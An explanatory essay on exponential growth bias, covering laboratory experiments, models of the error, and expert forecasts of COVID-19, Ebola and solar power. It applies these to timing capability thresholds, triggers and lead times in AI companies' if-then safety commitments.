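# Exponential growth bias among decision makers and the timing of AI safety triggers

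## Exponential growth and commitments made in advance

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth by treating it as closer to a straight line than it is. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s. In *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, the law professors Teichman and Zamir (2022) argue that the bias leads people to borrow too much and save too little, and helps explain why governments responded late to COVID-19 and climate change.

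The bias also matters for a newer kind of rule, the if-then commitment. Since 2023, a number of AI companies have promised to have certain safeguards in place if one of their models turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. Such a commitment has to take effect before any harm is visible, so somebody has to judge the ability while it still looks small, even though it may be growing fast.

### Steady addition and doubling

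A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period. In an example from Teichman and Zamir, an author who writes five pages a day has 5 pages after one day, 10 after two and 15 after three. A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in every period, so the gain grows with the quantity. If every bacterium splits in two each period, one bacterium becomes 2, then 4, 8 and 16. The table compares linear and exponential growth, both starting from 1.

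| Week | Adding 10 each week | Doubling each week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 |
| 3 | 31 | 8 |
| 4 | 41 | 16 |
| 5 | 51 | 32 |
| 6 | 61 | 64 |
| 7 | 71 | 128 |
| 8 | 81 | 256 |
| 9 | 91 | 512 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,024 |

The doubling quantity is the smaller of the two for five weeks, moves ahead in week 6, and is ten times larger by week 10. Growth can speed up without being exponential. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 rise by more each time, but the ratio of each number to the one before it keeps falling, from 4 to about 1.6. In an exponential series, that ratio stays the same.

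An exponentially growing quantity always takes the same time to double, however large it has become. If it starts at r₀ and has doubling time T, its size after time t is r₀ × 2^(t/T), and T equals the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the fractional growth rate. In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, the physicist Albert Bartlett approximates the doubling time as 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. Growth of 5% a year therefore means doubling about every 14 years, and growth of 2% a year about every 35. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by roughly a thousand, and twenty by roughly a million.

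A graph of exponential growth looks flat for most of its length because the vertical axis has to fit the latest value. One doubling time before the end, the curve is at half its final height. Ten doubling times before the end, it is at less than a thousandth, which on most graphs is less than the thickness of the printed line. In the legend of the chessboard, the inventor of the game asks a king for one grain of wheat on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The sixty-fourth square needs more wheat than the other sixty-three combined.

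The early weeks look flat because of the scale of the axis, since the percentage growth was the same all along. If the table ended at week 5 and the axis were stretched so that 32 reached the top, the curve would again look flat at first and steep at the end. An exponential curve has no point at which growth takes off, so anyone waiting for one will seem to find it in the last few doublings, whenever they look.

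Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, retold a French riddle about when to respond to exponential growth. A water lily doubles in size every day and, left alone, will cover a pond completely on day 30. The owner decides to cut it back once it covers half the pond. On what day will that be? The answer is day 29, which leaves one day to do the work. On day 25 the lily covers about 3% of the pond, and on day 20 about 0.1%.

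### Where the growth ends

Growth that looks exponential at first usually slows and levels off, forming an S-shaped graph called an S-curve. For example, a virus spreads more slowly once many of the people it could infect have already caught it or been vaccinated. Teichman and Zamir add that a single process may pass through several phases, and that researchers often disagree about whether a given process is exponential.

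The levelling off protects people only if it happens below the level at which the damage occurs, and someone who has to decide early has little help in judging whether it will. In the logistic, the standard formula for an S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the quantity is still growing at nine-tenths of its original rate. Data from that stage can hardly distinguish an S-curve from an exponential, and they give almost no information about how high the ceiling is.

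Extra room does not add much time either. In *exponential growth and doubling time*, a lesson from the US National Science Teaching Association, one bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00. The bacteria double every minute and fill the bottle at noon. With four times the space, they would fill it at 12:02. Likewise, if a danger level turns out to be four times higher than people thought, it takes two more doubling times to reach.

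It is uncertain which of these shapes AI progress will follow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes three plausible paths up to 2030. Progress could slow or plateau, for example because of a lack of data or energy. It could also continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A commitment written now has to work in all three cases.

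Exponential growth bias can distort guesses about how large a quantity will become or when it will reach a given level, and the second kind of error matters more for safety rules. Someone who has watched the doubling column up to week 3 has seen 1, 2, 4 and 8. If they expect the latest gain of 4 a week to continue, they will predict 36 for week 10, when the true figure is 1,024. They will also expect the quantity to take almost five more years to pass 1,000, when it will take seven weeks. Few people extrapolate this rigidly, and experiments can measure how far real guesses fall short.

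### A promise with a condition

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank, makes the general case for if-then commitments. Karnofsky wrote as an advocate, having helped develop the idea the year before. As he describes it, a developer names a capability and the safeguards that must be in place if a model has it, and promises to delay the model's release or further development if those safeguards are not ready.

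Karnofsky gives the example of an AI model whose step-by-step advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophe. He has in mind someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and he suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%. Under the commitment, the developer of such a model may release it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting this advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

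Bengio and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any agreement, framework or regulation that specifies actions to take when a predefined condition is met. Their definition does not include a promise to wait until safeguards are ready, so a late safeguard can leave a period without protection.

One reason for a developer to commit in advance, rather than decide as each new model arrives, is that people who disagree about when dangerous models will come can still agree on a conditional promise, or if-then commitment. Those who expect such models soon can expect the safeguards soon, while those who expect them in the distant future, or never, are agreeing to little more than some testing. Bengio and colleagues describe the problem this avoids as an evidence dilemma: policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave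 society exposed to serious harm. An if-then commitment lets them settle the response now and carry out most of it only if the evidence appears.

Committing in advance also gives people time to prepare. Karnofsky points out that dangerous capabilities could emerge quickly while the safeguards against them take a long time to develop. A developer that has said which safeguards it will need can hire people and start building them early. People who design tests can focus on finding out whether a model is close to the named capability. Regulators can later adopt whatever has proved workable.

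Karnofsky acknowledges that nobody can completely rule out a model having a given capability, since better prompting, further training or extra tools may bring out more than a test did. He adds that the risks that matter most may be ones nobody has written a commitment for. He does not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, so he wants regulation to follow. He also thinks the method is better suited to preventing a small number of discrete catastrophes than to dealing with harms that build up over many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may work well enough.

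### Threshold, trigger and lead time

Three terms describe the timing of this kind of commitment. Suppose a developer promises that if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, a filter will block that guidance.

The capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the commitment requires new safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes this threshold as the point where the ability would pose severe risk. In the example, the model reaches the threshold when its guidance gives the novice a one-in-ten chance of success.

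No one can directly observe whether a model would help a novice build a weapon. The ideal experiment, as Karnofsky describes it, would have one group of novices work on a real weapon with the model and compare them with a group working without it. Because that would be slow and would produce weapons, the developer needs a substitute, such as a test of 100 questions about things that go wrong in a laboratory. It decides that 60 correct answers will count, and that score becomes the trigger, the observable result that starts the required action.

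Lead time is the time between the trigger firing and the safeguard working, including the time people take to decide. If the developer spends two months checking and arguing about the score, then four months building and testing the filter, the lead time is six months, though planners can easily overlook the first two.

The lily pond shows why a trigger needs to allow for lead time. Suppose the owner needs five days to find a boat and someone to do the cutting. If the owner sends for the boat on day 29, when the lily covers half the pond, it arrives on day 34, four days after the lily has covered the whole pond. To start cutting on day 29, the owner has to send for the boat on day 24, when the lily covers less than 2% of the pond and most people would see no reason to hire one.

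Karnofsky allows for this with what he calls a buffer, which lets the commitment take effect when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present. The necessary size of the buffer depends on how much the capability can grow during the lead time.

Unlike the pond's owner, an AI developer can hold a model back while it finishes the safeguard. If every developer always did so, a late trigger would delay releases and cost money but would not reduce safety. However, holding back helps only once the trigger has fired, and only if the developer still controls the model. If the test is run too late or its threshold is too high, the model may already be in public use by then, or someone may have copied its weights. A long delay is also expensive while rivals carry on, and the later work on the safeguard begins, the longer the delay and the greater the temptation to drop the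 commitment.

If-then commitments remove only part of the need for forecasting, though their appeal is that they seem to remove all of it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that such commitments fix who acts and how without predicting when, so that tests serve as tripwires and not as forecasts. They call this a partial escape from prediction. Someone still has to estimate how fast capabilities will grow in order to decide how far below the threshold to set the trigger, how often to run the test, and when to start work on a safeguard that takes months. Even the planning benefit that Karnofsky describes begins with a developer's guess that dangerous models are some number of years away.

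The speed of growth also matters when people apply the trigger. A score of 20 out of 100 looks comfortably low to anyone who expects the next model to gain about as much as the last one did. If a score is just under the threshold, people may think they have time for another round of testing. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action altogether. They also argue that governments need to know who will act, and with what authority and resources, well before a model reaches the threshold.

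People make all of these judgments while the curve still looks flat. A trigger may not fire in time if the people who write or apply it misjudge how fast the ability behind it is growing.

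## How far people underestimate exponential growth

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1970 to 1974. As Teichman and Zamir describe the experiment, some participants had to predict the index for 1979 by intuition, and others had to say when it would reach 25,000 if nothing stopped it. Teichman and Zamir give 25,000 as the right answer for 1979, but an exact continuation of the curve reaches about 22,000.

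In some versions of the task, 90% of participants gave answers below half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave answers below a tenth of it. Asking for a prediction for each year in turn did not help. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978), people who went year by year multiplied by the same factor at every step, but the factor was too small.

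This experiment founded the field, but it has flaws. In 2022 Hanjo Hamann pointed out that the series is not truly exponential. The ratios between successive numbers are 2.33, 2.86, 2.75 and 2.69. The numbers are powers of e (about 2.718) rounded to whole numbers, and rounding distorts the small ones most. Someone who applied the lowest ratio, 2.33, for five more years would get about 10,000. The uneven ratios could therefore explain some of the answers below half of the correct figure, but not the answers below a tenth of it.

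Hamann also objected that air pollution need not grow exponentially, so participants could reasonably make different assumptions about the trend. This objection is harder to answer, because the instruction that nothing would stop the growth does not say that the percentage growth rate would stay constant, and most real growth eventually levels off. A participant who expected it to level off would have made a sensible forecast, but the experimenters would have scored it as an error.

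The 1975 percentages are therefore a poor measure of the size of the bias. Teichman and Zamir conclude that the critique does not undermine the later research. The best support for their view comes from compound interest questions, which most people answer too low even though the questions give a fixed rate and nobody has to guess whether growth will slow. People also underestimate growth that has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020), participants underestimated the previous five days' growth in coronavirus cases by 46% on average.

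### Falling numbers, extra data and a pond

Wagenaar's next experiments used series and stories much like the pollution index, so Hamann's point about context also applies to the absolute size of participants' errors. It is a weaker objection to the comparisons between different ways of showing the same growth, which are more interesting.

Population growth can also be expressed as a decline in square miles per person. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, tested whether people judge growth better in this declining form. They gave 21 declining series to 35 students in Utrecht, with 30 seconds for each series. A series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403 falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year, the same factor by which the pollution index rises, and reaches 3 after five more years.

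When students predicted the value of a falling series five years ahead, the best quarter gave roughly correct answers. The typical student also did far better than people do with rising series, but the weakest quarter did hardly any better. Other students estimated when each falling series would reach a given level. The correct answer was always 1980, and even the weaker students answered 1980 or 1982. This error is small, and this kind of question matters for a trigger, but the result comes only from falling series.

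In a second experiment, 27 students looked at 72 graphs, each with one curve rising towards the top edge and one falling towards the bottom edge. One curve started steep and then flattened, as exponential decline does, and the other started flat and then steepened, as exponential growth does. The flattening curve fell in half of the graphs and rose in the other half. Both curves would reach their edges at the same moment, but in 67% of the judgments the students said that the flattening curve would arrive first. It hardly mattered whether that curve was falling or rising. The preference was strong for sharply bent curves and absent for the gentlest ones.

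Timmers and Wagenaar explain both results by how much of the change people have already seen. In a falling exponential series, people have seen most of the drop, and the series cannot fall below zero. They have also seen most of the change in a flattening curve. In a rising series, nearly all of the increase is still to come, and its size is hard to judge from the numbers shown.

Seeing more data points from the same stretch of growth does not make people underestimate it less. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students in Leiden growth from 3 to 148, using three, five or seven data points. Students who saw only 3, 20 and 148 gave answers up to about three times as high as those who saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. The number of years the data supposedly covered made no significant difference.

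Wagenaar and Timmers found that students who saw only three points in a series were more willing to write down large numbers than students who saw more, probably because extra points make each step look smaller. But their comparison of slower and faster series showed that seeing fewer points did not make students more sensitive to the rate of growth. Someone who checks a quantity more often may get better data and still not see the growth any more clearly.

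In 1979 Wagenaar and Timmers published a task closer to the lily pond in the previous section. A square of 10 by 10 centimetres on a screen represented a pond, and small squares representing duckweed filled it exponentially. Participants had to predict how long the duckweed would take to cover the pond. Teichman and Zamir conclude from this task that when growth has a ceiling, people who underestimate the rate overestimate the time left.

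### Three models of the error

Researchers have proposed several formulas for how people estimate exponential growth. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) distinguishes models of how people think from "as-if" models, which are meant only to predict their answers.

In Wagenaar's model, a quantity grows as e^(bx), where b is the growth rate and x is the number of periods, but people estimate it as a·e^(βbx). Here β is the share of the growth rate that they perceive, and a reflects their general readiness to give large numbers. If both equal 1, the estimate is correct. In the later papers, a multiplies every step instead of the final result, but β means the same thing.

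Suppose a quantity doubles five times, growing by a factor of 32. With a = 1 and β = 0.2, the perceived growth is 32 to the power 0.2, which is 2, so five doublings feel like one. For most people looking at tables of rising numbers, β is about 0.2. For graphs it is about 0.04, which would make five doublings feel like an increase of 15%. For the pollution index, a β of 0.2 gives a prediction of about 400 for 1979.

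If β is 0.2 and a is 1, people perceive a doubling time five times as long as the real one, so they expect the quantity to take five times as long to reach any given level.

Gregory Jones argued in *Perception of inflation* (1984) that people never treat the growth as exponential, but extrapolate with a polynomial, a formula built from powers of time such as its square. The simplest polynomial through 1, 2 and 4 continues with 7, 11 and 16, whereas doubling gives 8, 16 and 32. Someone who extrapolates this way notices that the growth is speeding up but underestimates how much it will speed up.

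Wagenaar and Timmers found that people made lower predictions when they were given more points. If people fitted the simplest polynomial that passes through all the points, more points should have produced higher predictions, because the polynomial would contain higher powers. The table shows the predictions for the series that runs from 3 to 148. The students' answers are typical values calculated from the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to their results.

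| Data points shown | Simplest polynomial | Students' answers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 737 | about 780 | about 8,100 |
| 5 | 2,625 | about 440 | about 8,100 |
| 7 | 4,035 | about 320 | about 8,100 |

The polynomial fits the students who saw three points and fails badly for the others, though a simpler polynomial that ignores some of the points could still be right. Jones argued that a polynomial described the inflation estimates Gideon Keren had collected better than Wagenaar's formula did. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, replied that the underestimation itself was well documented but the mental computation behind it remained unclear. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately but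 sometimes mistook noisy exponential data for a quadratic curve, which favours Jones's view.

The economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff built a model around money. Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, suppose that a person mentally splits the interest on a sum into two parts. A share α goes on to earn interest of its own. The remaining share, 1 − α, sits idle, as it would under simple interest. If a sum P grows at interest rate i for t periods, the person believes that it will become

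P × [(1 + αi)^t + (1 − α) × i × t].

With α = 1 the formula gives the correct value, and with α = 0 it gives a straight line. One dollar at 9% interest grows to $2.37 in ten years. A person with α = 0 expects $1.90, and a person with α = 0.53 expects about $2.02.

Levy and Tasoff estimated α for a representative sample of Americans, who answered financial questions online for money and could use any calculator or ask anyone for help. The median α was 0.53. About a third had an α of 0, which means they ignored compounding completely, and 96% had an α below 1.

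Levy and Tasoff wanted a new model for several reasons. Wagenaar's formula predicts errors after a single period, before any interest has compounded. It also leaves out people who treat growth as a straight line, whom Levy and Tasoff found in large numbers. And it implies that people overestimate the remaining value of an asset that loses a fixed percentage each year, whereas Levy and Tasoff found that people underestimate it. An asset that loses 10% a year keeps 59% of its value after five years, but straight-line subtraction leaves only 50%.

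Timmers and Wagenaar had reported the opposite error: their students' estimates of where falling series would end were mostly too high. That result also counts against a pure straight-line account, because a straight line through a steeply falling series soon drops below zero. The speed of the fall may explain the disagreement. Timmers and Wagenaar's steepest series lost two-thirds of its value every year. The values they fitted to their slower series imply that, for losses of about 10% a year, the typical student would have answered too low, as Levy and Tasoff's participants did.

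The next table applies all three models to a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every period. Its values come from the formulas, not from measurements. Levy and Tasoff estimated α from questions about interest, and it may not be the same for growth this fast.

| How a person perceives the growth | After 5 periods | After 10 periods | Periods to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 32 | 1,024 | 10 |
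| Wagenaar, with a = 1 and β = 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 50 |
| Jones, with a quadratic through 1, 2 and 4 | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| Levy and Tasoff, with α = 0.53 | 11 | 75 | 17 |
| Levy and Tasoff, with α = 0 | 6 | 11 | 999 |

In all of these models, people underestimate growth, and the shortfall widens with each doubling. The models differ widely in how much time people think they have. A person with the median α would expect to have 17 periods when there are 10, while a person who extrapolates in a straight line would see no urgency at all. Correcting for the bias with a fixed multiplier would require knowing which model applies to which people.

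Probably no single model applies to everyone. Teichman and Zamir describe a study by Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer, who asked participants how they were thinking as they made their estimates. About a third multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods, as if the growth were linear. Others did the same and then added something for compounding, usually too little, and some guessed or miscalculated. The share who treated growth as linear matches the share of Americans whom Levy and Tasoff estimated to have an α of 0.

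Experience and context also seem to matter. People judge investments more accurately than economic growth, and Keren found that Israelis, who had lived through hyperinflation, estimated rising prices better than Canadians did. The evidence on education, sex and intelligence is mixed. Paying people more for accurate answers has not helped. In a study that Teichman and Zamir cite, raising the top reward from $15 to $75 had no effect.

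### Saving and borrowing

Survey data suggest that exponential growth bias persists outside quizzes, when people's own money is at stake. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman reported in 2009 that 98% of people guessed too low when asked to work out the interest rate implied by a debt and its repayments. In US household surveys from 1977 and 1983, people with a larger bias had more short-term debt relative to income, held a smaller share of their assets in stocks, and had lower net worth.

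Levy and Tasoff found a similar link in their sample. An α of 1 was associated with 62% more savings than an α of 0, after they adjusted for income, education, age and other characteristics. Part of this correlation may arise because people with savings learn about compounding by watching their interest grow.

A laboratory game gives more direct evidence that misjudging compound growth causes people to overspend. Levy and Tasoff had participants buy food for a simulated dog over several days while savings and debts grew at 75% a day. Participants spent too much early on, many went bankrupt, and they overspent most when their income arrived late. In a version without compounding, they overspent only slightly. Participants showed no sign of learning during the experiment.

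### Confidence in wrong answers

People who know they are bad at something can ask for help or use a tool. Levy and Tasoff tested whether people do this by offering to sell laboratory participants the correct answers to questions about compound growth. Wrong answers cost participants $13.94 on average, so a well-informed buyer would have paid up to that amount. Participants offered $5.76. From this gap, the researchers calculate that participants expected to earn 74% more than they did.

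Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, report that participants also overrated their ability to answer such questions with a spreadsheet. They argue that this overconfidence explains why no market has developed to correct the bias, because the people who most need help have too little interest in buying it.

*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) looked more closely at what people think is wrong with their answers. The 76 participants were second-year business students at a German university who had studied compound interest extensively the year before. Each student answered 14 household finance questions without a calculator. After each answer, the student estimated the chance of being within 10% of the correct figure and said how much they would pay to use a calculator on that question. All the students then answered the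 same questions again with a calculator. They earned up to €15 for accuracy and a separate payment for reporting their confidence honestly.

Without the calculator, the students on average gave themselves a 37% chance of being close, but they were close only 8% of the time. Even on the easiest questions, such as the future value of a single investment, they were 42% confident and were correct 11% of the time. For questions about future values, the median answer was 54% too low.

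The students were also willing to pay too much for the calculator, an average of €8.52 for a tool that improved their earnings by €7.04. Levy and Tasoff found what looks like the reverse, but their participants could buy the correct answer, which would have removed the whole error. A calculator removes only the arithmetic error and is no use to someone who does not know what to calculate. Cordes and colleagues had also just made the students state their confidence, and they suggest that people readily accept help once they have to face how unsure they are.

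The students lacked a sense of when the calculator would help. For each extra euro the calculator was worth to them on a question, they offered only 8 cents more for it. Their offers depended much more on how unsure they felt.

The gap was widest on the hardest questions, which asked about a savings plan with yearly payments, each growing for a different length of time. On these questions, the students offered €8.65 for a calculator that gained them €1.62. With the calculator, they thought they had a 59% chance of being close, but they were close 10% of the time. Setting a trigger is more like the savings plan than the single investment, because it involves combining an uncertain growth rate with a lead time and an interval between tests. A spreadsheet may make the person setting the trigger more confident without making the answer right.

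## Whether experts estimate growth better

Most people who write and apply AI safety commitments are specialists, while most experiments on exponential growth bias have tested students or members of the public. If training removes the bias, those experiments are a poor guide to how a safety team would judge a rising test score. Few researchers have given trained and untrained people the same growth problem. Expert forecasts of real epidemics and technologies are easier to find than such comparisons but harder to interpret, because the growth rate can change after the forecast.

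### Tests of trained people

Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009), in *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, ran four experiments in which people estimated how much an economy would grow in total. When annual growth was above 1%, both experts and laypeople clearly underestimated the total, though experts erred less. Compounding matters little at lower rates. Growth of 1% a year for 25 years totals 28%, close to the 25% you get by multiplying the rate by the number of years. At 5% a year the total is 239%, but multiplying gives only 125%.

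Mother Jones (2009) describes the 5% question, and Econlib (2009), an economics website, quotes the results. About 90% of participants answered too low, and only 10 to 15% gave an answer between half and twice the correct figure of 239%. Straight-line growth would give 125%, which is more than half the correct figure, so roughly three-quarters of participants must have guessed less than 125%. But a third of participants described multiplying the rate by the number of years, which gives exactly the straight-line answer. The two results are hard to reconcile unless they come from different experiments in the study.

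The people called experts in these experiments were, according to Teichman and Zamir, advanced students of economics and business administration who had taken relevant courses. The experiments therefore show the effect of a few years of coursework, and a career spent working with growth data might help more. The business students in Cordes and colleagues' study had also learned about compound interest, but their estimates were seldom close without a calculator.

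Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, make the stronger claim that the bias occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. They cite Christandl and Fetchenhauer's experiments and Levy and Tasoff's survey, but neither is a study of mathematicians, so the claim needs better support.

Even fewer studies test officials. Wagenaar and Sagaria gave an extrapolation task to members of a conservation committee of the Pennsylvania legislature, and concluded from their 1975 experiments that daily experience with growing processes did not reduce the error. This is the most direct evidence about lawmakers, but it is weak because it comes from one committee in one state, and Hamann's criticisms of the 1975 pollution task make the size of any error hard to interpret.

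Studies of people other than officials are also scarce. Berg and colleagues searched five databases for studies of how people perceive the exponential growth of infectious diseases. They found 365 separate records, read 50 in full, and by February 2022 had accepted 11 studies, covering both experts and laypeople.

### Forecasts of COVID-19

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports a survey of 140 experts and 2,086 laypeople in the UK, nearly all of them surveyed between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts, recruited through social media, included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists, with some in more than one group. Journalists were asking people in these professions for predictions at the time, but the sample does not represent the much smaller group of scientists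 who advised the government.

Everyone made four predictions for the end of 2020. The table gives the median answers, with a separate column for the laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

| Prediction | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
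| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |

Only the number of deaths is a direct count. The other outcomes are estimates based on fatality rates calculated by a team at Imperial College London.

The experts did best on all four questions, but their lead on deaths was small. The typical expert's estimate of the death toll was off by a factor of 2.5 and the typical numerate layperson's by a factor of 3.3, a difference that was not statistically significant when measured this way. The gap was much wider on infections, where the typical expert was off by a factor of 3.2, the typical numerate layperson by a factor of 8, and the typical layperson overall by a factor of more than 25.

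Knowledge of the disease probably explains much of that gap. A forecast of infections depends on how deadly the forecaster thinks the virus is. The median layperson thought it would kill 40 of every 1,000 people infected in the UK, more than three times the estimated rate. Anyone who believes this and expects 20,000 deaths should expect only 500,000 infections, even with a perfect grasp of exponential growth. The experts estimated the fatality rate much more accurately. Numerate members of the public did nearly as well as the experts at forecasting the death toll, where knowing the fatality rate helps less.

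Recchia and colleagues also asked participants to give a range for each prediction that they were 75% sure would contain the outcome. The ranges of someone who judges their own uncertainty well should contain three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, so they were overconfident, but much less so than laypeople, whose ranges contained 0.5 overall and 0.7 among the most numerate. For UK deaths, 36% of the experts' ranges contained the outcome, compared with 10% of those from laypeople overall.

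The experts' factor of 2.5 on deaths does not measure exponential growth bias, because UK deaths did not follow a single exponential curve in 2020. They rose in the spring, fell under lockdown, and rose again in a second wave. In April, a forecaster had to guess how long restrictions would last, how people would behave afterwards, and whether the virus would return in the autumn. A forecaster who made no arithmetic errors could have answered 30,000 by assuming that the government would keep infections low once it had brought them down.

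This objection is weaker when applied to the ranges. Forecasters in April knew they were uncertain about what the government would do and could have widened their ranges to reflect that, but most did not widen them enough.

Recchia and colleagues mention a survey in mid-March 2020 that asked laypeople in Germany how many people there would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The death toll passed the median answer 16 days after the survey. An error that appeared so soon can be explained without a second wave or a change of policy, so misjudged growth is a more likely cause here than in the British forecasts. The survey did not include experts.

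McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed a more specialised group of 41 US experts in modelling infectious disease. They ran 13 weekly surveys between February and May 2020, and 15 to 22 experts took part each week. The experts assigned probabilities to possible outcomes or gave a lowest, most likely and highest value. McAndrew and Reich turned each answer into a probability distribution and averaged these into a single group forecast.

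On five occasions between 16 March and 4 May, the modellers forecast the number of US deaths by the end of the year. The group's median forecasts ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, all below the outcome of 336,802. The same objection about policy and later waves applies to these forecasts. However, all five of the group's ranges contained the outcome. An official who read only the median would have prepared for too small an epidemic and missed the 45% chance, given in the 16 March forecast, of more than 250,000 deaths.

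The group's ranges did better than those of the British experts partly because they combined many people's answers. Suppose one expert is confident that deaths will be between 20,000 and 40,000, and another is confident that they will be between 100,000 and 300,000. Averaging their forecasts gives a range that covers both. Disagreement between experts therefore widens the group's range even if no individual expert allows for being wrong. The combined range may be too wide to plan around, however. The lower end of the group's range for US deaths was 6,000 on 16 March, and the upper end reached 1.7 million two weeks later.

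### Ebola and the opposite error

Experts do not always forecast too little growth. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of published forecasts, including both expert judgments and model results, of the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Only 37% of the forecasts fell between 50% and 150% of the actual number of deaths. Seven of the forecasts were best-case scenarios, and four of those were still too high.

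A forecaster who extends an early exponential curve for too long will overestimate how far an epidemic spreads. Growth slows as people change their behaviour and health workers isolate patients and trace their contacts. An alarming forecast can help prompt these responses and so turn out wrong. Someone trained to recognise exponential growth avoids projecting it as a straight line, but still has to judge when it will slow.

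A later Ebola outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, allowed a closer comparison between experts and models. Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, interviewed 15 experts, most of whom worked for the World Health Organization or the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Every month from November 2019 to March 2020, the experts forecast how many cases individual health zones would report. For each zone, an expert distributed 20 chips, each worth a probability of 5%, over a set of possible case numbers. The researchers compared these forecasts with two mathematical models, one in which infection could spread between any two zones and one in which it could spread only between neighbours.

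They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if cases reached a threshold, 0 if not). On this measure, the average of the experts' forecasts did about as well as the models. The models tended to be better at ranking zones by risk and were less biased when forecasting which zones would reach two cases.

The experts both underestimated and overestimated case numbers. In January they gave the zone of Beni no chance of 20 or more cases, and it reported 22. In February they gave Mabalako a 60% chance of at least two cases, and it had none. The outbreak was in decline during the study, so the results do not measure how well experts perceive exponential growth. But the experts were estimating whether a quantity would pass a set level within a set time, which is the sort of question a trigger raises. Years of relevant experience did not make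 them clearly better at this than a fairly simple model.

Munday and colleagues found three earlier studies that directly compared human forecasts with those of models, one on influenza in the United States and two on COVID-19 in Europe. In all three, people tended to forecast cases better than the models did. In the COVID-19 studies, a combination of models was better at forecasting deaths. This may be because deaths follow infections after a delay, so a model can calculate many of them from cases that have already occurred. Forecasting new cases depends more on news about restrictions and behaviour, which people can take into account before the effects appear in the data.

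### Forecasts of solar power

Installed solar capacity grew by 25% a year between 2010 and 2020, doubling about every three years. Past energy forecasts, which cover decades, consistently underestimated how fast people would adopt solar energy, according to Nijsse, Mercure and colleagues (2023) in *The momentum of the solar energy transition*. They give the example of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which revised the central scenario of its main annual publication, the *World Energy Outlook*, strongly in favour of solar only a year after the 2020 edition.

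This looks like exponential growth bias in a professional setting, but the projections came from computer models, and a model does not guess. Nijsse and colleagues suggest four features of the models that could have kept the projections low:

- Modellers used cost data that were out of date, which matters a great deal when costs are falling by 15% a year.
- Many models left out learning curves, the tendency of costs to fall as manufacturers produce more.
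- Some models set a maximum on how much solar capacity could be built.
- Some set a minimum below which the cost could not fall.

*The costs and benefits of environmental sustainability* (Ekins and Zenghelis, 2021) makes a related criticism, that conventional economic models of climate policy overstate the cost of moving to low-carbon energy because they omit how innovation builds on earlier innovation. When solar panels get cheaper, people install more of them, which makes the next panels cheaper still. A model in which the cost doesn't depend on how many panels people install cannot reproduce that cycle.

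A model that limits annual construction can make the same kind of error as human intuition. Suppose a country has 100 units of solar capacity and adds 25 this year. If a modeller assumes that it can never add more than 25 a year, the model will project 350 units after ten years, whereas growth of 25% a year would give about 930. A person who extrapolated by eye in a straight line would also arrive at 350.

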